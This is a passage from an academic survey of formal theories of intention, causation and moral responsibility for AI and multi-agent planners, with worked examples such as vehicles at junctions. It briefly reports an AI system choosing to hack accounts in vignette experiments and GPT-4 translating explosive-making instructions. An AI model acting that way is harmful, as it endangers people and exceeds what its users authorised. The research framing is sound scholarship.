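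If Louis had recognised his uncle at the last moment, hitting him would have had a utility of 100, and comparing utilities would make the accident count as intentional. Requiring that the agent had an alternative can prevent this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this requirement to Donald Davidson's climber, who is so shaken by the thought of dropping his companion that he accidentally lets go of the rope. They would say the climber had no other option at that moment, and a modeller could say the same of Louis once the car is out of control.

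The drive raises a harder problem than the collision. Louis set out in order to kill his uncle, and would have stayed at home if the death had been guaranteed anyway. If he had stayed at home, his uncle would have lived. So by these definitions, Louis intended to bring about the death by setting out, and setting out caused it, even though the death was an accident. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. The modeller can avoid this result by replacing "the uncle is dead" with a narrower outcome, such as "the uncle is dead by the method Louis planned". The problem matters a good deal when judging whole plans, because a plan can cause the intended harm in a way nobody planned.

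The problem of closeness affects this definition too. In the looping-track story, a bystander who diverts the trolley intends the man's death only if a single variable represents both hitting him and killing him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him, which at least ties the choice of variables to what the agent can imagine.

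An agent's intention can also depend on the set of alternatives considered. For example, someone might save George instead of Tom and Jim because saving those two would have ruined a pair of new shoes. The agent intended only to save George if the alternative is doing nothing, but also intended to spare the shoes if the alternative is saving Tom and Jim.

### Jones, Black and the poison

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of the Frankfurt case, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. If Jones does not poison Smith, Black will persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons Smith without prompting. As in the version with the idle device, his act is an actual cause of the outcome.

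Jones's degree of blameworthiness depends on the probability $p$ that Black would have succeeded. Smith dies with probability 1 if Jones poisons him and $p$ if he does not, so the degree is $1 - p$. If Jones has never heard of Black, $p$ is 0 on his own beliefs and he is fully blameworthy. If $p$ is 0.9, the degree is 0.1, and if $p$ is 1, it is zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and compare Jones with a voter whose candidate the army would have installed anyway. They add that we can hardly ever be certain that an outcome would have happened anyway.

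They also remark that Jones intends to kill Smith even when $p$ is 1. Their definition supports this only if $p$ is someone else's estimate. If Jones were certain that Smith would die anyway, and cared only about the death, he would gain nothing by poisoning Smith, and the formula would imply that he did not intend to kill him. The remark makes sense if the modeller uses Jones's beliefs to judge his intention and a better-informed person's beliefs to judge his blame.

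Adam in Shooting Match is treated just as leniently. If he is certain that Barney will shoot, his degree of blameworthiness for Victor's death is zero.

### Responsibility without a difference in the odds

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, rejects that result. If two assassins shoot a victim and each is certain that the other will do so, neither has raised the probability of the death, and nobody would be responsible for it. On Beckers's account, an agent is responsible for an outcome under three conditions:

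1. **Control.** The agent had control over the action. Beckers assumes that an AI system meets this condition whenever its program is running correctly.
2. **Causation.** The action caused the outcome.
3. **Belief.** The agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

The second half of the belief condition makes both assassins responsible. It also applies to Adam, and to Jones if he knows all about Black.

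Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed a belief condition that considers only the probability of *causing* the outcome. Beckers argues against it with an example in which a bomb has three detonators. The first works if switch 1 alone is on, the second if switch 2 alone is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, the colleague leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.

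| Switch 2 | Chance of an explosion | Chance that this choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| on | 1 | 0.4 |
| off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Leaving switch 2 off can count as a cause because it brings the first detonator into play when switch 1 is on. The assassin minimised his chance of causing the explosion by turning switch 2 on, so he is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition. But he also made the explosion certain, which seems a much better guide to his responsibility. Beckers therefore considers the probability of the outcome first and uses the probability of causing it only to break ties.

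Beckers uses the counterfactual NESS definition for the causal condition. Under plain NESS, if one sniper holds his fire and a second kills the victim, holding fire can count as a cause of the death, because it leaves the victim in the path of the second bullet. The counterfactual version doesn't count holding fire as a cause, because firing would also have caused the death through part of the same causal chain.

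Beckers objects to Halpern's definition of cause with a variant of the prisoner story. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner, but in this version C shoots only because B did not. Under Halpern's definition, A's loading becomes part of a cause, since the prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger. It is hard to see why C's reason for shooting should make A a contributor.

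Another objection, which Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, involves a gang leader who orders his gang to join him in shooting someone. Any one shot would have been fatal. Under Halpern's definition, the leader is the only cause, because nobody would have fired without him. By the same reasoning, a robot that carries out a harmful order alongside its owner would not count as a cause of the harm, which would be an awkward result. But this result depends on using one variable for both the leader's order and his shot. If the model separates them, all the shots together are a cause and each is part of it.

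Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It compares the action with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely and, among equals, makes the agent least likely to cause it:

$$d = \Delta_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{causing}})$$

Each difference is the increase in one of those probabilities, and $\alpha$ weights the second. Suppose two assassins shoot at the same moment, and everyone knew that the first shoots 90% of the time and the second 10%. The first assassin's shot raised the victim's chance of dying from 0.1 to 1, so $d = 0.9 + \alpha$. The second's raised it from 0.9 to 1, so $d = 0.1 + \alpha$.

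Responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame. The firefighters who burn a field ahead of a wildfire are responsible for the burnt field, just as Adam is responsible for Victor's death. Beckers leaves it to a later theory of blame and praise to weigh how good or bad the outcome was, what it prevented, and the downsides of acting otherwise. Conversely, an assassin whose bullet arrives after the victim has fallen is not responsible for the death, though Beckers still calls his act blameworthy.

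### Can a machine have intentions?

Beckers's conditions do not mention intention, which makes them easier to apply to a program. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires an agent with probabilities and utilities. A planner can represent these explicitly, but it is disputed whether a language model has anything equivalent.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible. On this view, responsibility requires commitments that an agent recognises as its own, and therefore thoughts that mean something to the agent. Keshet thinks a model's output, like a thermometer's reading, is about something only because people interpret it that way. Picking the next word at random from a probability distribution makes the output less predictable but, for Keshet, does not make the model its author.

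The point about randomness is right, but it does little to settle whether a model has intentions, because the same question arises when the model runs without randomness and always takes the most probable word. Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. It covers learning to predict text but not the reinforcement learning in which developers reward a model for what its own outputs achieve. Such training does not prove that a model has commitments, but it does mean that describing next-word prediction is not enough to rule them out.

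Other work is divided. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires according to theories that define these by how a system is disposed to behave and reason. Theories that require a human-like inner organisation may exclude such agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people sometimes attribute to them.

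*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that an observer can test without settling this dispute. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was among its reasons for acting. This test is simple to apply to a classical planner. If a robot plans to switch on a lamp, but drops that step when the room is already lit, it intended to light the room.

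They apply the test to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, did change course.

Their definition also corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which counts only the best possible result as intended. Suppose a video recommender scores highest when a user falls asleep with the app running, and its recommendations cannot affect whether this happens. Under the older definition, the recommender intends this outcome but not the ordinary viewing it actually causes. Under the new definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision causes in its own model of the world.

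The behavioural test has clear limits. GPT-4, a model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle, or that the added sentence may have changed its goals. They also accept that the test may attribute intentions to almost anything that adapts, since a thermostat that turns off the heating when someone lights a fire would pass.

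*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a graded measure of intention, meant to guide human oversight and not to assign blame to machines. Evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence, then average the scores. The proposal still needs validation, and the equal weights look doubtful. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest of five levels, although people do not normally say that someone intended what they could not foresee.

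### Do the same principles apply to artificial agents?

The principles that govern harm by humans may not apply to a machine, even if it has goals. Eggert (2023) examines this problem for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. On the usual view, violating a person's right means breaching a duty to that person. Current AI systems decide whom to harm without having duties, so it is unclear whether the people they harm are wronged at all.

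Eggert considers three replies and finds each inadequate. We could treat the harm as bad luck, like a lightning strike, but victims would lose the stronger claim to compensation that a wrong gives them. We could say that rights violations don't require a responsible agent, but then a falling rock could violate a right. Or we could program machines to behave as if they had duties, but they still wouldn't understand or care about the reasons behind those duties.

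Eggert also argues that the principles themselves differ. A person may give their own life priority over the lives of strangers, but it is doubtful that a regulator may let a car do the same for its passenger. Similarly, fear or confusion may excuse a soldier who kills an innocent person, but these excuses do not apply to a weapon. The argument about cars is stronger, because an excuse removes blame without making the act permissible. The soldier's case therefore shows a difference in blame but not in the principles of permissible harm.

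The most troubling possibility is that handing the footbridge push over to a robot might make it permissible. If pushing the man is wrong partly because of what using someone that way involves for the agent, that part of the wrong disappears when the agent is a robot that lacks whatever makes this matter. Eggert suggests that designers could avoid this by relying on reasons that concern the victim, such as a rule never to kill civilians. The no-harm test already relies on such a reason, since its verdict depends on what happens to the man and not on who or what pushes him.

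### How people assign cause and blame to AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story about bank accounts being hacked and rated each party from 0 to 100. In the first experiment's story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system chooses to do it by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the loss and 78 for blame, compared with 42 and 45 for the user.

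The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who made the decisions:

| Who decided | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The but-for test cannot explain the results in the first row. Participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. They apparently gave weight to who had made the harmful choice. Giving the AI its own goal as well made almost no further difference.

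A third experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles. Participants rated a human who hacked accounts on an AI's orders at about 84 for causing the loss, compared with 62 for the AI that had followed a human's orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI to refuse.

The ratings also depended on which other agents were in the story. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored their results lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's. When the story described the AI as a language model directing a separate tool, and the AI chose the hacking, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would give the user the same degree of blameworthiness in both versions, because dividing the AI into parts does not change how likely the user's request was to lead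 to harm. This seems to be an advantage of the formula. However, the experiments all used variations on one crime, and people's ratings of a fictional AI are not evidence that a real one deserves blame.

Studies of human agents suggest that people connect intention with permissibility more closely than Scanlon or Thomson would. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), participants rated an act as less permissible, and its harm as more intended, when the harm was avoidable and served as a means. But people often disagree about particular cases. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each of 62 moral dilemmas from psychology papers. For 29 of the dilemmas, between 40% and 60% of people thought the act permissible, so a formal account has no clear majority opinion to match in those cases.

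## Predicting responsibility when several agents act

A planner can use responsibility to choose between plans before acting, as well as to assign blame afterwards. Choosing is harder when other agents act at the same time, because the planner does not know what they will do. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) describes an agent that checks whether each of its possible plans might leave it responsible for a bad outcome.

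### Joint plans and outcomes over time

In their model, all agents act simultaneously at each step. A *joint plan* gives each agent a sequence of actions, all of the same length, and doing nothing is always an available action. An action's effect can depend on what another agent does in the same step, which is how the model represents collisions.

Every agent knows how actions work but may be unsure about the initial state. It considers a set of initial states possible, and this set always includes the true one. It knows nothing about the other agents' plans, so it treats all plans as possible for them.

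Parker and colleagues state outcomes in *linear temporal logic over finite traces*. A finite trace is a history that ends, here the sequence of states and actions that a joint plan produces. The logic adds these operators to "and" and "not":

- $X\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$: $\psi$ holds at some point, and $\varphi$ holds until then.
- $F\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at some point.
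- $G\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds from now until the end.

"$F$ collision" means that the vehicles collide at some point, and "$G$ not collision" means that they never do. Such a formula can describe a harm that an agent later repairs, so the modeller does not have to add the permanent fact that the no-harm test requires.

### Making it happen, letting it happen, contributing to it

An agent can be responsible for an outcome $\omega$ in three ways:

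- **Active responsibility.** The agent makes $\omega$ happen. Its plan guarantees $\omega$ whatever the others do, and some other joint plan would have avoided $\omega$.
- **Passive responsibility.** The agent lets $\omega$ happen. $\omega$ occurs, but the agent could have avoided it with a different plan while everyone else kept to theirs.
- **Contributive responsibility.** The agent is a needed part of a group that ensures $\omega$. The group's plans guarantee $\omega$, but they would not do so without the agent's.

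Passive responsibility resembles the but-for test, but the alternatives include those in which the agent takes an extra action as well as those in which the agent omits one. The bystander who leaves the switch alone is therefore passively responsible for the five deaths.

Suppose three men push a car off a cliff, and moving the car takes at least two of them. None of the men is actively responsible, because one man's pushing does not guarantee the fall. None is passively responsible either, because the other two would have pushed the car off without him. But any two of them form a group that guarantees the fall, and neither could do it alone, so all three are contributively responsible. Parker and colleagues adapt this idea from Braham and van Hees.

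The definitions make each of Julius Caesar's assassins actively responsible for his death, because each stab was enough to kill him. They deal less well with preemption. If Adam and Barney are both agents in Shooting Match, each one's plan guarantees Victor's death, so both are actively responsible, even if Victor was dead before Barney fired.

Nobody is responsible for an inevitable outcome. Without the requirement that some joint plan avoids $\omega$, everyone would be actively responsible for the sunrise, since the sun rises whatever anyone else does. The other two definitions exclude inevitable outcomes automatically, because each requires a case in which $\omega$ does not occur. Responsibility therefore depends on whom the modeller treats as having a choice. If Barney has no alternative to shooting, Victor's death is inevitable and Adam is not responsible for it in any of the three senses.

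If an outcome was avoidable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. The plans of all the agents together guarantee the outcome. If agents are removed from this group one at a time, the guarantee must end at some point, because the empty group cannot guarantee an avoidable outcome. The agent whose removal ends the guarantee was a needed part of the group at that point.

### What the agent has to know

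Parker and colleagues also define versions of responsibility that require knowledge. For active responsibility, the agent's plan must guarantee the outcome from every initial state the agent considers possible. If the host with the unlabelled jars happens to serve arsenic, they are actively responsible for the guest's death, but not in the version that requires knowledge, because the guest would have lived if the jar had held sugar.

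For passive and contributive responsibility, the agent only needs to consider the outcome possible. It always meets this condition because it considers the true initial state and every plan of the others possible, so the versions with and without knowledge are the same. The host is therefore passively responsible no matter how unlikely the arsenic was. Parker and colleagues would prefer to require that the outcome was reasonably likely, but their model has no probabilities.

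### Two vehicles at a junction

In their main example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction. In each of two steps, a vehicle can move or wait. A vehicle that moves alone gets across. If both move while neither has crossed, they collide and cannot move again. Each vehicle has four plans, which give these results:

| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2: move, move | Vehicle 2: move, wait | Vehicle 2: wait, move | Vehicle 2: wait, wait |
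|---|---|---|---|---|
| move, move | collision | collision | both cross | only 1 crosses |
| move, wait | collision | collision | both cross | only 1 crosses |
| wait, move | both cross | both cross | collision | only 1 crosses |
| wait, wait | only 2 crosses | only 2 crosses | only 2 crosses | neither crosses |

Suppose both vehicles choose "move, move" and collide. Vehicle 1 could have avoided the collision by waiting one step, so it is passively responsible. It is not actively responsible, because vehicle 2 could have waited instead. The two plans together guarantee the collision, but neither does alone, so vehicle 1 is also contributively responsible. The same is true of vehicle 2.

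Before moving, vehicle 1 does not know what vehicle 2 will do, or even whether it has already crossed. Vehicle 1 *anticipates* a kind of responsibility if its plan could lead to that responsibility under at least one initial state it considers possible and one plan of vehicle 2. Each of the three plans that include a move has a collision in its row, and vehicle 1 could have avoided each collision with a different plan. Every plan except "wait, wait" therefore exposes vehicle 1 to passive responsibility for a collision.

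But "wait, wait" guarantees that vehicle 1 never crosses, so vehicle 1 would be knowingly and actively responsible for not crossing. If vehicle 1 knew that vehicle 2 had already crossed, it could move without risking responsibility for a collision, because none would be possible. Vehicle 2 can foresee the same things if it has not yet crossed, because it has to consider the true state possible.

An agent can always find a plan that does not expose it to knowing active responsibility for a given harm. Parker and colleagues suggest that this could help to make planning agents provably safe. But avoiding active responsibility guarantees little. At the junction, the plan "move, move" does not expose a vehicle to active responsibility, because neither vehicle can force a collision alone. Two vehicles that avoided only active responsibility could therefore still collide.

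### Coordinating without communication

Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent chooses a plan that cannot make it passively responsible for a harm, the harm will not happen unless it was inevitable.

To prove this by contradiction, we suppose that an avoidable harm happened anyway. Some agent $i$ would then be a necessary member of a group whose plans guaranteed the harm. Without $i$, the group's plans would not guarantee it, so some combination of plans for $i$ and the outsiders avoids it. If the outsiders keep their plans from that combination but $i$ returns to its actual plan, the harm happens, and $i$ could have avoided it by acting differently. So $i$'s plan exposed $i$ to passive responsibility, which contradicts the assumption that it did not.

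The three men at the cliff show why this is useful. None of them can guarantee that the car stays put, since the other two might push it. But each can see that his push would be decisive if exactly one of the others pushed, whereas standing still could never send the car over. If all three avoid passive responsibility, they all stand still and the car is safe, even though they have not spoken to each other.

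The theorem applies only if every agent has such a plan. Suppose the vehicles share the goal of both crossing without colliding. Every row of the table has at least one failure that vehicle 1 could have turned into a success with a different plan, so no plan is free of anticipated passive responsibility. One vehicle has to go first, and they need a signal or a traffic rule to decide which.

It also requires everyone to follow the rule. One man standing still does not save the car if the other two push.

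### Computing responsibility

For plans of a fixed length, deciding whether an agent is passively responsible and deciding whether it anticipates passive responsibility are both NP-complete. An initial state, plans for the other agents and a better plan for the agent are enough to prove that it anticipates passive responsibility. Checking that a plan carries no such risk is therefore co-NP-complete, like the no-harm test.

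Anticipated contributive responsibility is also NP-complete, because an agent anticipates contributive responsibility exactly when it anticipates passive responsibility. Attributing contributive responsibility after the event may be harder. A program has to search through the groups an agent could belong to and check whether outsiders could have prevented the outcome in each case, so the problem is in $\Sigma_2^P$, one level above NP. A program can attribute active responsibility with two calls to a solver for NP problems, but may need polynomially many for the version that requires knowledge and both anticipated versions.

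Parker and colleagues also sketch how existing planners could do these checks. To test for anticipated passive responsibility, the program duplicates every object and has the planner search for two histories side by side. The plan is risky if the planner finds a pair in which the other agents act identically, but the harm occurs when the agent follows its intended plan and does not occur when it does something else.

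### Who is to blame when a team plan fails

*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) deals with a team that has agreed who does what and has then failed. In its example, one contractor must lay cables for traffic signals before another surfaces the road. A contractor performs a task if the earlier work has made it possible and the contractor intends to do it. If the cables are laid but the second contractor does not turn up, that contractor's absence is the cause of the failure.

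For more complicated failures, they use Halpern's definition of actual cause. For a given cause of the failure, let $k$ be the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed to show that it is a cause. If $m$ of the variables in the cause belong to one agent, that agent's *degree of responsibility* is $m/k$, or the largest such value if there are several causes.

In another version of the example, the surfacing contractor must also do a preparatory task before anyone can lay the cables, and none of the work gets done. The surfacing contractor fails to do two tasks, but the cable contractor never has the chance to start, so nobody knows whether it would have turned up.

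| Would the cable contractor have turned up? | Cable contractor's responsibility | Surfacing contractor's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0 | 1 |
| no | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An agent's *degree of blame* is its expected degree of responsibility, given the observer's uncertainty about what happened. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness instead measures how much an action raised the chance of the outcome.) If the two cases are equally likely, the cable contractor's blame is 1/6 and the surfacing contractor's is 5/6. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents intended to do their tasks unless there is evidence against it. This presumption would reduce the cable contractor's blame to zero.

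In general, deciding whether something is part of a cause is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Causes are easier to find in team plans because the plans' equations contain no negations. A program can find one in polynomial time by starting with everything that went wrong and going through the items one at a time, dropping each if correcting the rest would still have saved the plan. Deciding whether an agent's degree of responsibility reaches a given value is still NP-complete, but it takes polynomial time if each task has only one set of earlier tasks that can make it possible.

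Unlike Parker and colleagues' definitions, this approach gives degrees of responsibility. But it applies only where the agents had agreed on a plan, and it assigns responsibility after the failure, from an outside observer's point of view.

### From plans to strategies

A fixed sequence of actions cannot react to events. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a *strategy*, which specifies what the agent does after each possible series of moves by its environment. The paper considers one agent facing an environment and leaves settings with several agents to future work.

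Strategies make it harder to assign passive responsibility after the event, because the record shows what the environment did but not how it would have responded to a different action. De Giacomo and colleagues count the agent as passively responsible if at least one environment strategy that fits the record would have let the agent avoid the outcome.

They also distinguish responsibility with an excuse from responsibility without one. One strategy *dominates* another if it achieves the goal against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against. An agent is *inexcusably* passively responsible if it could have avoided the outcome with a strategy that dominates its own. Not knowing what the environment would do is then no excuse, because the other strategy was at least as good in every case.

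In one example, a robot looks after a plant that should get water exactly once in the day, and it may rain. If the robot waters the plant in the morning and it rains in the evening, the plant gets water twice. The robot is passively responsible because never watering would have worked. But if it had not rained, never watering would have failed and watering in the morning would have worked. No strategy dominates either of these two, so the robot has an excuse whichever it chooses.

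A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy strictly improves on it in this way. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent anticipates no inexcusable responsibility exactly when its strategy is best-effort. Such a strategy always exists, so an agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility. However, finding one takes a lot of computation. The problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, or on the order of $2^{2^n}$ steps, where $n$ is polynomial in the size of the input.

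Reactions also explain a difference between these definitions and Halpern's. Kerkhove and colleagues turn a causal model into a game in which each agent chooses the value of its own variable. An agent whose variable depends on another agent's variable moves after that agent. In their example, a semi-autonomous car has an obstacle in front of it and the driver is distracted. A detector signals the obstacle, the driving assistant brakes, and the car doesn't collide with it. If the detector had not signaled, the assistant would not have braked, so the signal is a but-for cause of the car's safety.

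In the same case, Parker and colleagues' definition of passive responsibility holds the assistant's action fixed. The assistant then brakes even without a signal, so the detector gets no credit. An account that uses fixed plans leaves out what one agent achieves by influencing another.

In the game, a group's choice is a but-for cause of an outcome if and only if the group could have prevented the outcome while everyone else reacted according to the causal model, and the group contains no unnecessary members. The published proof does not cover the second condition. For causes that depend on holding other facts fixed, one has to know those facts before building the game. Each game also covers only one context, so uncertainty about whether the driver is distracted requires a second game.

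### Dividing responsibility with the Shapley value

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, add probabilities and divide responsibility between the agents. They begin with a yes-or-no definition adapted from the NESS test, then measure each agent's share with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a total among people who produced it together. One imagines the agents joining a group one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over all the orders in which they could join. For a set of agents $N$, agent $i$'s share is

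$$D_i = \sum_{J \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|J|!\,(|N|-|J|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(J \cup \{i\}) - v(J)\bigr)$$

Here $v(J)$ is the probability of the harm if the members of $J$ do what they actually did and everyone else does their best to prevent it.

In one example, two vehicles approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one stops. A vehicle that brakes may still slide, with probability 0.2 for vehicle 1 and 0.6 for vehicle 2. If neither brakes, they crash.

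- With both vehicles in the group, a crash is certain, so $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$.
- If only vehicle 1 is in the group, vehicle 2 brakes and slides with probability 0.6, so $v(\{1\}) = 0.6$.
- In the same way, $v(\{2\}) = 0.2$.
- If both brake, they crash only if both slide, so $v(\varnothing) = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$.

| Order of joining | Vehicle 1 adds | Vehicle 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
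| 2, then 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Vehicle 1 is more responsible because its brakes were better, so it could have done more to prevent the crash. The shares add up to 0.88, the avoidable part of the risk. The remaining 0.12 would have existed even if both had braked, and nobody is responsible for it. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable risk, that agents with equal contributions get equal shares, and that an agent who contributes nothing gets zero.

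Mu and Najib then let agents consider responsibility when choosing a strategy. Each agent maximises its payoff minus $\lambda$ times its own degree of responsibility, where $\lambda$ sets how much responsibility matters to the agent. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. They show that one can compute such an equilibrium in polynomial space if the outcome is that something eventually happens or never happens.

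### Avoiding responsibility or avoiding harm

An agent that minimises its own responsibility does not necessarily minimise harm. The two aims are fairly close when there is a single harm and a yes-or-no test for responsibility. A plan is free of anticipated passive responsibility only if, whenever it fails to avoid the harm, every other plan would have failed too. An agent concerned only with that harm could not choose a better plan. But such plans often do not exist, and agents usually care about more than one outcome.

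Suppose vehicle 1 at the dry junction is an ambulance. Waiting frees it from responsibility for a collision but makes it actively responsible for failing to reach the patient. Parker and colleagues leave the comparison of plans with several such outcomes to future work. Any comparison would have to consider how bad and how likely each outcome is, as a planner that minimises harm already does.

Likelihood matters even with one outcome. If the morning will be dry and the chance of rain in the evening is 90%, a robot that never waters the plant reaches its goal 90% of the time, while a robot that waters it in the morning reaches its goal 10% of the time. Neither robot is ever inexcusably responsible for failing.

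Dividing responsibility creates a further gap, which can be calculated for the snowy junction. The table applies Mu and Najib's formula to each combination of choices:

| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Chance of a crash | Vehicle 1's share | Vehicle 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| brakes | does not brake | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| does not brake | brakes | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 |
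| does not brake | does not brake | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Suppose a crash does 100 units of harm, $\lambda$ is also 100, and vehicle 2 saves time worth 30 units by not braking. If vehicle 1 is not braking, vehicle 2's decision not to brake raises its own responsibility by 0.24, a penalty of only 24 units, so it does not brake. But the decision raises the chance of a crash by 0.4, an expected harm of 40 units. The other 16 units are assigned to vehicle 1, whose responsibility rises from 0.48 to 0.64 although it has done nothing different. Holding each vehicle responsible for the full increase that its choice causes would correct the incentive, but the responsibilities would then total 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which is more than the 0.88 available to divide.

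Team plans have a similar weakness. If only one contractor fails to turn up, that contractor's degree of responsibility is 1. If two others also miss one task each, it falls to 1/3. Someone who intends to stay at home can therefore reduce their responsibility by persuading colleagues to do the same, which leaves more of the road unbuilt.

Agents can also lower their responsibility by being less able to help. When neither vehicle brakes, vehicle 2's share is 0.6 if its brakes always work, 0.24 if they fail 60% of the time, and zero if it has no brakes. An owner who wanted only to minimise the vehicle's responsibility would remove the brakes. The modeller can eliminate this incentive by including the owner's earlier decision in the game. If the owner could have fitted the unreliable brakes but did not, the share is 0.24, the same as for having them and not using them.

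## Uncertain outcomes and conflicting moral theories

The no-harm test compares the final states of a plan and its shortened versions, so each must have exactly one final state. Many real actions, however, have several possible outcomes. An operation that saves most patients may kill one in a hundred, so its harm has to be described as a list of possible harms with probabilities. A fixed sequence of actions is also a poor choice in such cases, because the agent should react to what happens. Planners therefore replace the plan with a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state and time.

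A ban on causing harm is hard to apply to a policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the question of how someone who thinks killing an innocent person is always wrong should judge an action with a minuscule risk of killing one. Forbidding any risk would rule out driving. Forbidding only risks above some limit would let an agent split a large risk into smaller ones that are each allowed. With a limit of 1% per action, a hundred actions with independent risks of 0.9% would all be allowed, although together they have about a 60% chance of killing someone.

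The same article discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, who can prescribe one of three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which. A fully informed doctor would never choose A, but Jill clearly should prescribe it. If a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, the expected utilities are 90 for A and 0 for each of the others. A test for uncertain situations therefore has to use what the agent could know when choosing.

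### Defending a choice from every outcome

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed *hypothetical retrospection*. Before choosing, the agent imagines each possible outcome and asks whether, looking back, the choice would be defensible given what the agent knew when making it. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) implements this procedure as a program.

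In Hansson's example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses the coin and loses can defend the choice by pointing out that an even chance of the holiday was worth far more than an apple. A person who took the apple has no comparable defence, so the procedure selects the coin toss. Hansson distinguishes a flaw in the decision from ordinary regret, and Kolker and colleagues call such a flaw *negative retrospection*. Jill's decision had no such flaw, though she may regret that she didn't happen to pick the cure.

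For each possible outcome, the program constructs an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An argument for a different action *attacks* this one, under a given moral theory, if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Does this outcome violate the theory when the other action's outcome does not?
2. Was this action more likely than the other to violate the theory?

For utilitarianism, the questions are whether the outcome has lower utility and whether the action had lower expected utility. Because of the second question, a reasonable gamble is not open to attack just because it went badly. The program chooses an action with no outcomes open to attack or, if there is none, the action least likely to lead to an outcome that is.

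The test case was a university library system that has identified, from other students' loans, a book that would help someone revise for an exam the next morning. Recommending it raises the student's chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.54, but there is a 5% chance that the other students discover how the system used their data. If passing is worth 1 and discovery −1, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for not recommending it, so the system recommends it. If discovery is worth −5, the expected utility of recommending falls to 0.29 and the system does not. The system also withholds the recommendation if only passing has a utility but a second theory forbids misusing data, because every outcome of recommending then breaks that rule.

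When utilitarianism is the only theory and all utilities are on one scale, this procedure always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Nothing can attack that option, because the answer to the second question is always no. Any option with a lower expected utility can be attacked, because at least one of its outcomes is worse than some outcome of the best option. Retrospection can therefore make a difference only when there are several theories or when values don't fit on one scale.

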